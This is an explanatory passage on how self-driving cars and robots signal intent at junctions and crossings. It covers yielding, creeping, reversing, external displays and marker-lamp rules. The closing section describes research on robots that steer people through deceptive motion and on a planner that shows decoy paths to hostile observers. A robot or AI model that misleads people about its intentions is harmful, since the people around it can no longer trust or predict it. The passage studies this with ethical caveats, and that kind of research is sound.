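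Claiming priority out of turn was also difficult. When a car that should have yielded sped up and its driver held up a palm, participants yielded more often than before, averaging 4.12 out of 5. The average was 4.94 when the car had priority and the car and driver behaved the same way.

When both cars were going straight, the law gave priority to the car on the right. Although 87% of participants knew this rule, it made no significant difference to their behavior. They tended to yield, without much confidence, whichever side they were on. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, a driving simulator study by Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), 46 of 50 New York drivers named order of arrival as an important factor in deciding whether to yield, and 36 named the other car's turning direction. Only four mentioned yielding to the right in a tie. A car that waits for a driver on its right may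 be following the law, but that driver may not know why it is waiting.

Kitazaki and Myhre's participants were at least 30 years old, saw the junction from above and could take as long as they liked to answer. On the road, people have to notice the slowing from a distance and decide within a second or two, so they may learn even less from a small change of speed.

Drivers also accept some breaches of the order of arrival. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin observed one, which they call piggybacking, while working as social scientists at Nissan (*Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles*, 2016). Suppose a red car is crossing the junction and blocking a blue car, which is next in line. A yellow car that arrived after the blue one but has a clear path crosses at the same time as the red car. The yellow car goes out of turn, but the blue car couldn't have moved anyway. Drivers also piggyback on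 cyclists, and pedestrians on other pedestrians.

Piggybacking was easy to explain to Nissan's engineers because their software already tracked the order of arrival and which paths were clear. It is also a useful test of whether a car can interpret other drivers' behavior. A car whose software tracks only the order of arrival may treat the yellow car as breaking the rules and wait longer than necessary. In the game's terms, the yellow car gains a turn without making the blue one worse off, so the blue car's driver has no reason to object.

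### Inching forward

Early in Google's self-driving car project, one of its cars got stuck at a four-way stop. The software was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, and they never quite did. Google later had its cars creep forward when other drivers didn't let them take their turn, to show that the cars intended to go.

Nextgov's *These Robots Act Differently When You're Around* (2016) describes how even drivers who know they should wait may roll a little too far into a four-way stop, or inch forward at the wrong moment and stop again. Other people make allowances for this, but it can look erratic enough to keep a cautious self-driving car from moving at all.

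Google's car had misread other drivers' slow rolling as a sign that they wanted to go first. Creeping forward made the car's own intention clearer to those drivers, who could then resolve the situation by waiting, but it didn't make the car any better at interpreting them. A car can become easier for drivers to read without getting better at reading them, and vice versa.

The game may explain why a small movement can be enough. If B thinks that A will go with probability p, B should wait whenever p is above 18%, because a collision is so much worse than a delay. A slight creep that raises p from 10% to 20% would change B's best choice. With these payoffs, A has to signal a yield much more clearly than a claim to go first, because B should go only if p is below 18%. If B starts out thinking that A is equally likely to go or wait, A's movement has to be at least 4.5 times as probable from a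 waiting car as from one that is going.

Just standing still may not meet that standard, because every car at a stop sign stands still for a moment, including those about to go. The longer a car stays there, the more likely it is to be yielding, but by the time people can tell, much of the time that a clear yield could have saved has been lost.

### Reversing to let someone go first

A car that backs away from the junction gives stronger evidence that it isn't about to cross. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) found that their software produced this movement without anyone programming it as a signal.

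Most planning software predicts where other drivers will go and then keeps out of their way. Sadigh and colleagues' software also predicts how a driver will respond to the car:

1. The researchers recorded one person driving in a simulator. They used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that finds the reward that best explains someone's behaviour. The reward combined speed, position and heading on the road, and distance from other cars.
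2. For each plan that the automated car could follow over the next few moments, the software calculates what a driver with that reward would do in response.
3. It chooses the plan that leads to the best outcome for the car once the driver has responded.
4. The car carries out the first step of the plan, and the software then plans again from the new situation.

In symbols, the software looks for the plan u_R that maximises

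R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

where x is the current situation, R_R is the car's reward and u_H* is the driver's best response to the plan. Game theorists call this a leader–follower game, because the car moves as if it could commit to a plan and the driver then makes the best of it.

At the four-way stop, the researchers gave the car an extra reward if the person went first. The car backed up slightly instead of simply waiting. Dragan, one of the paper's authors, explained to Nextgov that the driver model had learned from highway driving that people speed up when there is more space between them and other cars. Backing up creates more space, so the model predicts that the person will go.

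As an invented example, suppose crossing the junction is worth 1 to the driver, minus a penalty of 3 × exp(−(d/2)²) for being near the other car, where d is the distance between them in metres as they pass. Waiting is worth 0. If the other car would be 2 metres away, crossing is worth −0.10, so the driver waits. If that car backs up 1 metre, making the distance 3 metres, crossing is worth 0.68, so the driver goes.

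This explanation leaves out what the driver believes about the car's intention. In step 2, the driver is assumed to know the car's plan for the next few moments, so has no need to infer it. A real driver doesn't know the plan and may read the reversing as a sign that the car is yielding, because a car that was about to go would have little reason to reverse. The same reasoning applies to the robot that backs away from a doorway. The car's movement can be legible even though nobody programmed the software to make it so.

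Ten licensed drivers tested the car in a two-dimensional simulator, using a steering wheel and pedals. Significantly more of them went first when the software rewarded the car for letting them through than when it rewarded only the car's speed and safety (p < 0.0001). But the car rewarded only for speed and safety usually crossed first itself, so the result shows that the software can get people to go ahead, but not that reversing works better than standing still, which is what a designer would most want to know. It also doesn't show whether people responded to the extra space or to a clearer intention.

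Reversing can be dangerous on a real road, because a driver close behind may have nowhere to go and someone walking behind the car may not expect it to move backwards. According to Nextgov, a more sophisticated model might not make the car reverse if doing so risked a collision, or if the other driver didn't need the encouragement. The researchers also modelled only one other driver, and it isn't clear how to formulate the problem with three other cars at the junction, each responding to all the rest.

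### Inching forward to test the other driver

Drivers don't all respond the same way. Someone looking at a phone, for example, may not notice that another car has started to cross. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extended the method so that the car could find out what kind of driver it was dealing with.

The software estimates the probability that the driver is attentive rather than distracted, and updates it with Bayes' rule after each thing the driver does. It models a distracted driver as someone who gives less weight to avoiding collisions. The car also earns a reward for reducing its uncertainty, so it favors movements that attentive and distracted drivers would respond to differently.

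At a junction, a self-driving car can inch forward to help determine whether another driver is paying attention. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its software initially assigns a 50% probability to the driver being attentive rather than distracted, and that 80% of attentive drivers would slow down if the car crept forward, compared with 20% of distracted ones. If the driver slows down, the probability that they are attentive rises to 80%. If the car had stayed where it was, both kinds of driver might have carried on in the same way, and the probability would have stayed at 50%.

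If the driver seems attentive, the car then goes ahead. Otherwise, it stops or even backs up to make room. Google's cars inched forward to show that they intended to go, while this car does so to gauge whether the other driver is attentive. The movement may do both at once, since a driver who brakes in response has probably concluded that the car intends to go.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 tried the system in three driving situations while either watching the road or playing a game on a phone. The software judged their attention significantly more accurately when the car tested them than when it only observed them. Across all trials, it estimated the probability that a person was paying attention at an average of 66% when they were and 34% when they weren't. These averages include the early moments when the software had little data, but they still leave a lot of uncertainty for a car about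 to drive in front of someone.

Testing drivers this way can also be dangerous. The researchers found that the car's ordinary reward for safety and progress sometimes didn't stop it from getting too close to the other car, and there were simulated collisions. The car learns most from inching forward when the other driver might not react, but that is also when inching forward is least safe. A cautious design would let the car creep forward only while an inattentive driver still had room to pass.

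*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* also used the method to infer drivers' intentions. To find out whether a driver beside it was trying to merge, the car slowed down and moved aside, which gave a driver who wanted to merge a reason to start. A clear yield at a four-way stop could work in the same way, because a driver who responds by going shows that they have understood it.

In a later summary, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh calls the resulting behaviour more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. The studies support the idea that cars can affect what drivers do, but they don't show that drivers understand the cars. Whether a car should influence people's decisions is a separate question.

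### A car that responds, a car that yields and a car that never does

The driver in Sadigh and colleagues' model responds to the car, but people also expect a car to respond to them. Yang and colleagues tested this expectation in virtual reality with three kinds of automated car. Each of the 50 participants met all three kinds at four junction layouts. Both approaches had yield signs, and the automated car matched the participant's speed so that they would arrive at about the same time.

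The responsive car used a neural network trained on earlier encounters between human drivers. While the network classified crossing as inappropriate, the car kept slowing down and checking again. The "yield" car slowed down, kept a low, constant speed until the edge of the junction, and then drove through. The "never-yield" car drove through regardless of what the participant did.

After each encounter, participants rated how familiar the other car's behaviour was and how hesitant, relaxed and stressed they had felt. The analysis covers the 544 of 600 encounters in which participants noticed the other car. The last three rows of the table show differences from the ratings for the responsive car, in points on the questionnaire's scales.

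| | Responsive | "Yield" | "Never-yield" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (0–10) | 8.27 | 7.30 | 7.41 |
| Hesitance | – | 0.39 higher | No significant difference |
| Relaxation | – | 0.55 lower | 0.90 lower |
| Stress | – | 0.49 higher | 0.78 higher |

The car that was meant to yield made people the most hesitant, but it didn't yield clearly, so this doesn't show that yielding is a bad idea. The car approached slowly and steadily, which could mean either that it would let someone pass or that it would gradually drive through, and in the end it did drive through. One participant couldn't tell which it was going to do. Another called it pushy, because some drivers inch ahead to hurry other people along. The result fits the earlier finding that very slow cars can confuse pedestrians.

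The never-yield car was easy to read. It made people no more hesitant than the responsive car did, and one participant said its firm decision made it easy to know that they should yield. But it was also the most stressful of the three cars, with 20 participants calling it aggressive and 15 calling it reckless. A car can therefore make its intention clear and still be unpleasant to meet. Similarly, people in the hallway walked smoothly around the fixed-side robot but did not rate it as more competent.

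People can also find a car's behaviour familiar without approving of it. One participant reached the junction first, but the never-yield car went anyway. The participant reported being very hesitant and very stressed, yet rated the car's behaviour 10 out of 10 for familiarity because it reminded them of inconsiderate drivers they had met.

The responsive car did well on every measure, but the study can't show that its responsiveness was the reason. Its network had learned from human drivers, so it may also have slowed down or pulled away more naturally. A fairer test of yielding would include a car that always stops early and well back, then waits there until the other driver has gone. The published results cover only what people said about their experience. The simulator recorded how they drove, but the paper leaves that analysis for later, so we don't know whether the responsive car saved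 time or prevented conflicts.

### Why stopping isn't neutral

Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen's *The Halting Problem* questions the view, common among engineers, that stopping is the safe choice when a car's software is unsure. The researchers studied YouTube videos that people had filmed from inside self-driving cars. They examined 18 hours of footage from 70 videos, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023).

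In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street. The car slows as it approaches, and the parents wave it on. It stops next to them anyway for 11 seconds. They start to cross, the car moves off, and they jump back onto the pavement.

The car didn't recognise the wave giving it permission to go. It then failed to make its own intentions clear, because people who see a car stop beside them and stay there for 11 seconds can reasonably conclude that it is letting them cross. Better recognition of hand gestures would have prevented the encounter, but even a car that can't recognise gestures could have avoided the dangerous part by staying where it was until the family had crossed.

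In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown, who has filmed self-driving cars in the United States, describes a similar pattern between cars at four-way stops. The self-driving cars drive up to the junction, stop, and take a very long time to decide whether to go. When they do start, another car sometimes starts at the same moment, and they stop again. The other drivers can't tell whether the self-driving car is going.

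The game produces the same long waits and occasional simultaneous starts when neither side has a signal. Human drivers usually avoid them because they notice when another car slows or moves slightly, and they react at once. A car that takes several seconds to respond to such a movement may start just as the other driver has given up waiting for it. The car therefore has to recognise an offer to yield before the other driver withdraws it, and accept it quickly enough for that driver to notice.

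Hannah Pelikan, who films people's encounters with self-driving shuttle buses, says in the same account that human interaction has no "time-out mode". People keep interpreting a machine after it has stopped. If they make room for the machine, she argues, it should be able to accelerate quickly to take the opportunity. *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) similarly describes drivers as combining elements of movement to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. Other drivers may read a car's stop during this exchange as an offer, even if none was intended.

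The videos are good evidence that these problems occur and of how they unfold second by second, but not of how often they occur, because people are more likely to upload a strange encounter than an uneventful one. The 2023 study also covered earlier versions of the cars' software, although Brown's more recent account suggests the trouble at four-way stops has continued.

### Cars in service

As Waymo has expanded, its cars have met more of these situations. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the company was deploying driverless cars in 15 US cities and that the cars kept meeting situations for which they had no script. One participant in Yang and colleagues' study recalled encounters with Waymo cars in San Francisco in which both sides stopped and "stared at each other for up to 30 seconds", usually until the participant went first. Both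 sides were being cautious, and neither recognised that the other was yielding.

A long stop can affect many more people than the two drivers at the front. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) quotes a post about six Cruise cars that had stopped at a San Francisco intersection for 20 minutes. Traffic came to a standstill, and people didn't know what to do.

Dark traffic signals create the same problem on a larger scale, because drivers have to treat each junction as a four-way stop. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars stood still at dark signals while waiting for remote staff to confirm what to do. The cars' caution and the backlog of requests caused the delay, rather than how the cars moved. But a driver facing one of them couldn't tell whether it was yielding, waiting for instructions or broken.

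Other failures have little to do with legibility. BroBible's *California Driver Films Waymo Trying To Make A Left Turn* describes a video in which a Waymo car has a green turn signal, but police officers seem to be directing traffic instead. The car edges into the junction towards oncoming vehicles. Its intention is clear enough, but it is in danger because it failed to interpret the officers' directions. More expressive movement would have warned other drivers a little sooner, but it wouldn't have made the car wait.

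More assertive driving could shorten the standoffs, since a firm start is easier to read than a hesitant one. Assertiveness helps when it is the car's turn or the other driver has clearly offered to wait. At other times, as the never-yield car shows, it replaces one driver's uncertainty with another's stress and relies on everyone else to avoid a collision.

When the other car is also driverless, movements designed for people may not help. After several Waymo cars got into a standoff on a San Francisco street, AI expert Banafa told California Insider (*Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*) that the safety systems had worked, but that each car acts independently to stay safe, which can cause confusion when they meet in a tight space. Two cars with identical software may both yield, wait for the same length of time and then both start. They could break the tie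 by waiting for different random periods or, as Nextgov suggests, by communicating wirelessly. But nearby human drivers wouldn't receive the wireless messages, so they would still need to tell from the cars' movements which one was about to go.

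## Movement compared with lights, text and sound

A self-driving car that is going to wait at a junction could light up a sign instead of stopping early or backing away. The sign would not delay the car, and it could be more precise than any movement. In the earlier example with three objects in a row, no path made it clear that the hand was reaching for the middle one, but a spoken word would have made this clear.

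Movement needs no screen or speaker, and people can follow it whatever language they read. It is also hard to fake, because it is part of the action itself. Suppose a car slows from 10 m/s to 2 m/s before a crossing and then drives on. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it takes 4 seconds to get back to 10 m/s, which gives a pedestrian who has misread it some time to step back. If the car instead lights up a sign but stays at 10 m/s, a pedestrian who believes the sign doesn't get that extra time.

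A sign also works only if people know what it means. *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021) found that people understood a car's display and predicted the car's behaviour more easily after someone had explained the display to them. Explaining a display to everyone who might encounter it is possible in a warehouse but not on city streets.

### A four-legged robot

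Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, compared several kinds of signal on one four-legged robot, Spot. They made 78 clips, of about 10 seconds each, of Spot at a crosswalk, turning, passing someone or starting to move. Spot gave no signal in some clips and one or two signals in the others: lights, text on a display, a spoken phrase, or a body movement such as leaning to one side before a turn or crouching to yield.

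The researchers recruited 210 people online. Each watched ten clips, chose what the robot would do next from six options, and rated their confidence and trust from 1 to 7.

| Signal | Correct predictions | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 14% | 4.7 |
| Body movement | about 44% | 4.2 |
| Lights | about 58% | Not significantly different from no signal |
| Audio | about 82% | above 5.5 |
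| Text | about 88% | above 5.5 |

Without a signal, people did no better than random guessing among the six options, yet they were fairly confident. Body movement tripled their accuracy but made them slightly less confident. Trust did not differ significantly between the signals. Legibility requires an observer to be confident as well as correct, so the body movements made Spot only partly legible.

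The test favoured text and audio. The phrases named the action, such as "turning left", and "turn left" was one of the answer choices, so people only had to read or listen. The videos also showed the display enlarged. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that online video may make explicit signals look more effective than they would in person, where there is noise and people may stand at the wrong angle to read a screen.

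The study also offers little evidence on whether a robot should take a less efficient path. Spot's path stayed the same within each situation, and only its posture changed. Cohen and colleagues count posture as implicit communication, but a bow doesn't help the robot reach its destination, so it is closer to a gesture. They also hadn't optimised the movements for legibility. Plain words were clearer than these improvised postures, but a well-planned path might do better than the postures did.

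### Movement with a signal in reserve

A robot can rely on movement most of the time and add a signal when movement isn't enough. Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, developed software for a wheeled robot whose path crosses a person's. The software predicts how the person will respond to the robot's movement and to vibrations from a wearable device. One long vibration means the robot will go first, and three short ones mean the person should. In simulation, the software used the vibrations only when it was unclear who should go first. When one of them was much nearer to the crossing point, the robot relied on movement alone.

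Twelve people tested three versions of the robot, with ten practice trials and ten measured trials for each version. The robot gave way in some trials and went first in others.

| | Movement and vibration | Movement only | Collision avoidance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passed in front when the robot was giving way | 94% | 72% | 33% |
| Person passed in front when the robot was going first | 11% | 50% | 55% |
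| Trust (1–7) | 6.58 | 4.58 | 3.33 |

Movement alone worked fairly well when the robot was giving way, because the robot slowed down early. Adding the vibration did not improve the result significantly. When the robot was going first, half of the people still passed in front of it with movement alone, and adding the vibration reduced this to 11%. An explicit signal may be most useful for showing that a machine will not yield.

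With both kinds of communication, people walked about 30 cm less than when the robot only avoided collisions. But they had to wear the device and learn its code, and after each practice trial the researchers told them what the robot had intended. This would be practical for people who work with a robot every day, but not for passers-by.

### What a display adds to braking

An external human–machine interface, or eHMI, is a display or sound that a car directs at people outside it. *Not all explicit cues help communicate* used eye tracking to measure what such a display adds when a car is already braking. Sixty-one young adults watched videos of a car approaching at 50 km/h. In the yielding videos, the car braked for 5 seconds and stopped 4 metres short of the viewer. In one version, a pedestrian icon on the front of the car started flashing when the braking began.

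With the icon, people decided to cross about half a second before the car stopped, on average, compared with about 0.6 seconds after it stopped without the icon. They decided about a second sooner without the car braking any harder. They also rated the icon version clearer, at 8.7 out of 9, compared with 7.1 to 7.5 for the others. Roof sensors and text identifying the car as self-driving attracted people's attention but did not speed up their decisions.

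The car's movement still largely determined whether people crossed in front of it. More than 90% crossed when it yielded, and 92% let it pass when it didn't. A flashing car icon, which meant the car would not yield, made the situation clearer to people but did not change how quickly they decided. Slightly more people crossed in front of the car when it showed this icon. The researchers did not test whether that increase could be due to chance, but some people may have taken any flashing icon as an invitation to cross.

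In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi, 2025), pedestrians crossed earlier and more confidently when cars had displays, and they considered text and an external speedometer more necessary than sound. *eHMI for All* (2026) reports that pedestrians, drivers and cyclists in virtual reality all trusted the car more and felt safer when it had a display.

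Joshi, Block and colleagues (2023) are more cautious in *Advancing the State of AV-Vulnerable Road User Interaction*, where they describe the effectiveness of displays as unclear and note concerns about distraction. They cite an earlier experiment in which pedestrians relied on how a car moved rather than on its display, but still thought that self-driving cars needed displays. People's enthusiasm for a display is therefore weak evidence that they would use it. Visual displays also don't help blind pedestrians, and few studies have tested alternatives for them at noisy junctions.

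### When the display and the movement disagree

A display can fail, or come on before the car has started to brake. Suppose that a pedestrian initially thinks a car is equally likely to yield or drive on. These numbers are invented:

- A "yielding" display appears on 99% of cars that are going to yield and 1% of those that aren't.
- At this distance, 10% of cars that are going to yield have not yet slowed down, compared with 95% of those that aren't.

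If the pedestrian looks only at the display, the probability that the car will yield is 99%. If they also notice that the car hasn't slowed down, and the two cues are independent, the probability falls to about 91%, which leaves about a 1 in 11 chance that it won't stop. A pedestrian who has learned to trust displays may step out without checking whether the car is slowing.

The model that Che and colleagues built behaves similarly. In one test, the robot signalled that it would go first, then slowed to give way. The simulated person believed the signal at first, but gradually changed their mind as the robot slowed. This delay would matter much more if a car signalled that it would yield and then kept going. The researchers could not measure what real people believed, so the test shows only that the model behaves plausibly.

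Cohen and colleagues showed people conflicting signals, such as text announcing a right turn while Spot turned its body to the left. The researchers expected these conflicts to damage confidence and trust, but confidence was no lower than with no signal, and trust fell only slightly. It may be worrying that participants were not more suspicious, since a conflict could mean the machine is faulty, though they were watching clips at home and risked nothing by being wrong.

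Accurate displays can also mislead people. On a road with several lanes, a pedestrian may take one car's display as a sign that the whole road is safe. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), a virtual reality experiment, found that displays could mislead pedestrians in this way about a car in another lane, and that messages written from the pedestrian's point of view, such as "walk", misled them more than messages about the car. A stopping car can give the same false impression, but "walk" sounds more like permission to cross.

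*Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) warns that too much trust can make pedestrians complacent. It suggests that cars could synchronise their displays and their yielding, and recommends that displays add to the movement cues people already use. This would also help on roads where only some cars have displays, because pedestrians would still have to judge the other cars by their movement.

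A signal can sometimes explain a movement that people would otherwise misinterpret. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025), self-driving cars projected their intended paths onto the ground. Without the projections, some pedestrians thought a car slowing to yield had malfunctioned. People trusted the cars more with the projections, but nine participants had trouble reading them quickly enough when several cars were changing what they were doing, which was when people most needed to know what would happen next.

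### Asking to change lanes

Drivers already combine movement with an explicit signal when they change lanes. Lee, Britten and colleagues (2023), in *Coming In!*, tested how well four requests worked in heavy traffic. Fourteen people sat in a virtual car and could press a button to let a car from the next lane in ahead of them. It made its request in one of these ways:

- Active roll: the car's body tilted by 2.5 degrees.
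- Turn signal: the car used only its turn signal.
- Lateral movement: the car moved 0.75 metres towards the participant's lane.
- Gap matching: the car drove up to the vehicle ahead of the participant, then slowed down to stay beside the gap.

The car also used its turn signal in the three movement conditions, after it had begun to move.

| Request | Participants who let the car in |
|---|---|
| Lateral movement | 100% |
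| Turn signal | 53.8% |
| Active roll | 46.1% |
| Gap matching | 46.1% |

People rated lateral movement as the clearest request, but also as the most aggressive. Some felt unsafe, and one was angry that the car was trying to squeeze into such a small gap. People often didn't recognise active roll and gap matching as requests until they saw the turn signal. Both did about as well as the turn signal alone, since the percentages suggest a difference of only one person.

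Lateral movement may have worked partly by putting pressure on people. The other driver can freely refuse a turn signal, but refusing feels dangerous when the car has already moved 0.75 metres closer. So the movement's success doesn't prove people understood it better, although their clarity ratings suggest they did. The participants also weren't driving, so they couldn't respond by braking or closing the gap. Lee and colleagues suggest adjusting the speed and size of the sideways movement to make it less aggressive.

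### What the rules allow

The new exterior lights that regulators are considering show only that a car is driving itself and don't make its next move legible. These automated driving system (ADS) marker lamps are usually turquoise. According to Just Auto, Mercedes-Benz says they let police see whether the person in the driver's seat is allowed to do something else.

Even this simple message works only if cars use it consistently. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, points out that if cars show turquoise lights when they aren't driving themselves, a police officer can no longer tell whether the driver should be paying attention.

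The United States does not require marker lamps, but SAE International's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025) gives voluntary guidelines for them. Future Transport News reports that Mercedes-Benz received a permit to test the lamps in California and another to fit them to production cars in Nevada, starting with 2026 models. In 2025 NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, announced plans to amend the national lighting standard for automated vehicles without manual controls.

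NHTSA's October 2026 proposal would allow but not require cyan marker lamps, according to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*. A car could have four to eight of them. They would have to shine steadily and could come on only when nobody is expected to watch the road.

Many cars in China already had turquoise self-driving lights when the industry ministry told carmakers to stop fitting them. Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026) reports that the ministry did so because the existing standard permits only white, yellow, amber and red exterior lights. Other drivers had complained that the lights were too bright and badly placed.

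In October 2026, the ministry published a draft standard that would allow blue-green marker lamps only on cars with at least Level 3 automation, which can drive themselves under certain conditions. The lamps would switch on and off automatically with the driving system, according to *国标拟新增自动驾驶系统标志灯要求 L2及以下禁用* (新华网, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. They would be optional, and the standard would take effect on 1 January 2028, according to *标准修订给车灯安全使用“划红线”* (岳倩, 2026). The standard would also ban moving cars from displaying "emoji" effects with their lamps, because these could distract other people.

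United Nations working groups, whose vehicle regulations many countries apply, were still discussing marker lamps for automated driving systems (ADS) in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) summarises a proposal from that month for lamps that shine steadily. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one draft from June would make front and rear lamps mandatory, but an industry position paper from April does not propose making them mandatory.

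Automated cars can use ordinary turn signals and brake lights to show what they will do next. But brake lights face backwards, so a pedestrian in front of a car without an extra display has to judge mainly from its movement whether it will stop.

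## When being read becomes influence, deception or exploitation

When a car backs away from a junction, the other driver can see that it will wait. The movement also gets that driver to go. Software that can predict how people will respond to a movement can serve three different aims:

| Aim | What the software maximises |
|---|---|
| Legibility | The probability the observer gives to the machine's true intent |
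| Influence | The machine's reward after the person has responded |
| Deception | The probability the observer gives to a false intent |

Legibility and deception differ in whether the belief they give a person is true. Influence changes what the person does, so it can work through a true belief about the machine, a false one or none.

### Three cars at a junction

The reversing car's movement is meant to influence the driver, because the car's planner predicts only what the driver will do. The movement is also legible, since the car really is going to wait. The same movement would be deceptive if the car backed up to make the driver less wary and then went first.

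A car that edges out to make other drivers brake is also influencing them. If it goes once they slow down, they have read its intention correctly. But if it is only checking whether they are paying attention, they may think it is more likely to go than it is.

Suppose a self-driving car at a stop sign detects a driver approaching too fast. It lurches forward as if to cross, the driver brakes, and the car then waits, as it had planned to. The driver's slower speed is safer, but the car influenced the driver by deception, because the driver braked only in the false belief that the car was about to cross.

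A movement that gives people a false belief isn't necessarily deceptive. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a driverless car that met highway patrol officers holding back traffic in November 2026. It edged towards an opening near the patrol cars, hesitated, and gave up after the officers closed the gap. Anyone who expected it to go through was wrong, but the car seems to have changed its plan, and nothing suggests that its software chose the movement to mislead them.

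### Deceptive motion

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, define deceptive motion as motion that tricks an observer into believing the robot isn't moving towards its actual goal. They use the same observer model as for legible motion, but choose a decoy goal and maximise

∫ P(G_decoy | path up to t) dt

When there are only two goals, this means minimising the probability of the true one. The robot can also keep the two goals as close to equally likely as possible, or alternate between suggesting one and the other.

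In the worked example, the hand starts at (0, 0), the true goal is at (1, 4) and the rival is at (−1, 4). The observer's belief at the halfway point depends on which way the hand goes:

| Path goes through | Aim | Probability of the true goal | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 2) | Legible | 0.76 | 4.56 |
| (0.5, 2) | Efficient | 0.61 | 4.12 |
| (0, 2) | Ambiguous | 0.50 | 4.24 |
| (−1.5, 2) | Decoy | 0.24 | 5.70 |

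The decoy path mirrors the legible one up to the halfway point, but then the hand has to come all the way back. The decoy path is 38% longer than the efficient path, while the legible path is 11% longer and a path that hides the goal is only about 3% longer.

Dragan and colleagues asked six people and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a dot on a screen. In about two thirds of cases, people exaggerated the movement towards the wrong goal. The researchers then showed 313 people part of a path that their software had generated and asked where the dot was going. Exaggerating towards the wrong goal fooled people most, followed by an ambiguous path straight up the middle, and then a path that switched between goals. Many viewers of the ambiguous path were very confident that the dot was heading for one side, so a machine that only withholds information can still leave people with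 false beliefs.

The method also worked for a robot arm in a test with 120 people. Viewers who were fooled relied on the principle of rational action, saying that the first movement would have been inefficient if the robot had been reaching for the other bottle. When the arm finally turned towards that bottle, some dismissed the turn as an adjustment of its angle.

In another experiment, 12 people played a game in which they had to guess which bottle the robot would take and grab that bottle first. After two rounds of direct reaches, the robot made a deceptive one. People then rated it a better opponent but trusted it significantly less. Seven thought it had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, two attributed the deception to a programmer and three thought the arm had to move that way. One person's trust didn't fall, because the robot had broken no rules.

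Deception also becomes less effective with repetition. In a test with six rounds, the decoy path fooled everyone in the first round, but by the last it was significantly less effective than the ambiguous path. With only two goals, people can learn to pick whichever one the robot isn't suggesting. Dragan and colleagues tried a mixed strategy in which the robot deceived people in the first round, then chose at random between deceiving them and moving legibly. This fooled people more often overall than either of the other strategies. However, the random choices produced four deceptive rounds and two legible ones, so someone who always believed the robot would have been wrong two thirds of the time. The researchers expect the advantage to disappear over many more rounds.

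Some deception is harmless because people have agreed to it, such as feints in sport. Dragan and colleagues also mention physical therapy, where misleading patients about how hard they are pushing can get them to push harder. That is more questionable, since patients who agreed to the treatment may not have agreed to be misled. Wagner and Arkin (2011) developed an algorithm for deciding whether a social situation warrants deception. Dragan points out in the thesis on legible motion that a robot that can calculate how deceptive a movement is can also avoid deceiving people by accident.

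### Legible to some people and obscure to others

Designers may have good reason to hide a robot's destination from some observers. If a robot carries medicine through an apartment building, the recipient should know it is coming, but the neighbours needn't know whose door it is going to. A security robot may need to show its colleagues where it is heading without revealing this to a burglar.

Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, developed a planner called DUBIOUS for such cases. Each observer can see only part of the area and has a weight M between −1 and 1, positive for friendly observers and negative for hostile ones. The aim is to find the path that maximises

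Σ M × legibility (friendly observers) + Σ |M| × (1 − legibility) (hostile observers)

where each legibility score covers only the part of the path that the observer can see. The software starts with a straight path, tries many random variations and moves towards the better ones. For hostile observers, an engineer chooses between a decoy strategy, which suggests a false goal, and an avoidance strategy, which keeps the robot out of their sight.

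The table shows the legibility scores. A good path has a high score for friendly observers and a low one for hostile observers.

| What the observers can see | Path | Friendly observer | Hostile observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile observer only | Straight | – | 0.440 |
| | Decoy | – | 0.266 |
| | Avoidance | – | 0 |
| Views overlap partly | Straight | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
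| | Avoidance | 0.540 | 0 |
| Friendly view lies inside hostile view | Straight | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Hostile view lies inside friendly view | Straight | 0.442 | 0.431 |
| | Decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

The robot can inform one observer and mislead or avoid the other when their views overlap only partly. If one view lies entirely inside the other, the decoy lowers both scores by nearly the same amount. Two people who watch the same movement and reason in the same way will reach the same conclusion, so the robot can't mislead only one of them.

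The weights are meant to settle this conflict, but they don't always do so well. In the case where the friendly observer's view lies inside the hostile observer's, the weights are 1 for the friendly observer and −0.25 for the hostile one. Under the formula, the straight path the software started with scores 0.431 + 0.25 × 0.558, or about 0.57, but the decoy path it ended with scores only 0.54. The software can end with a worse path because it optimises a related cost that rewards suggesting the decoy, rather than the formula itself.

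The avoidance strategy's score of 0 is also slightly too favourable. The researchers assume that an observer who sees nothing gives the true goal no probability, but a real observer could still guess it. They calculated all of the results for simulated observers whose positions and loyalties the robot knows. Yammanuru and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile observer may learn to recognise a deceptive movement the robot repeats, as people did in the six-round test.

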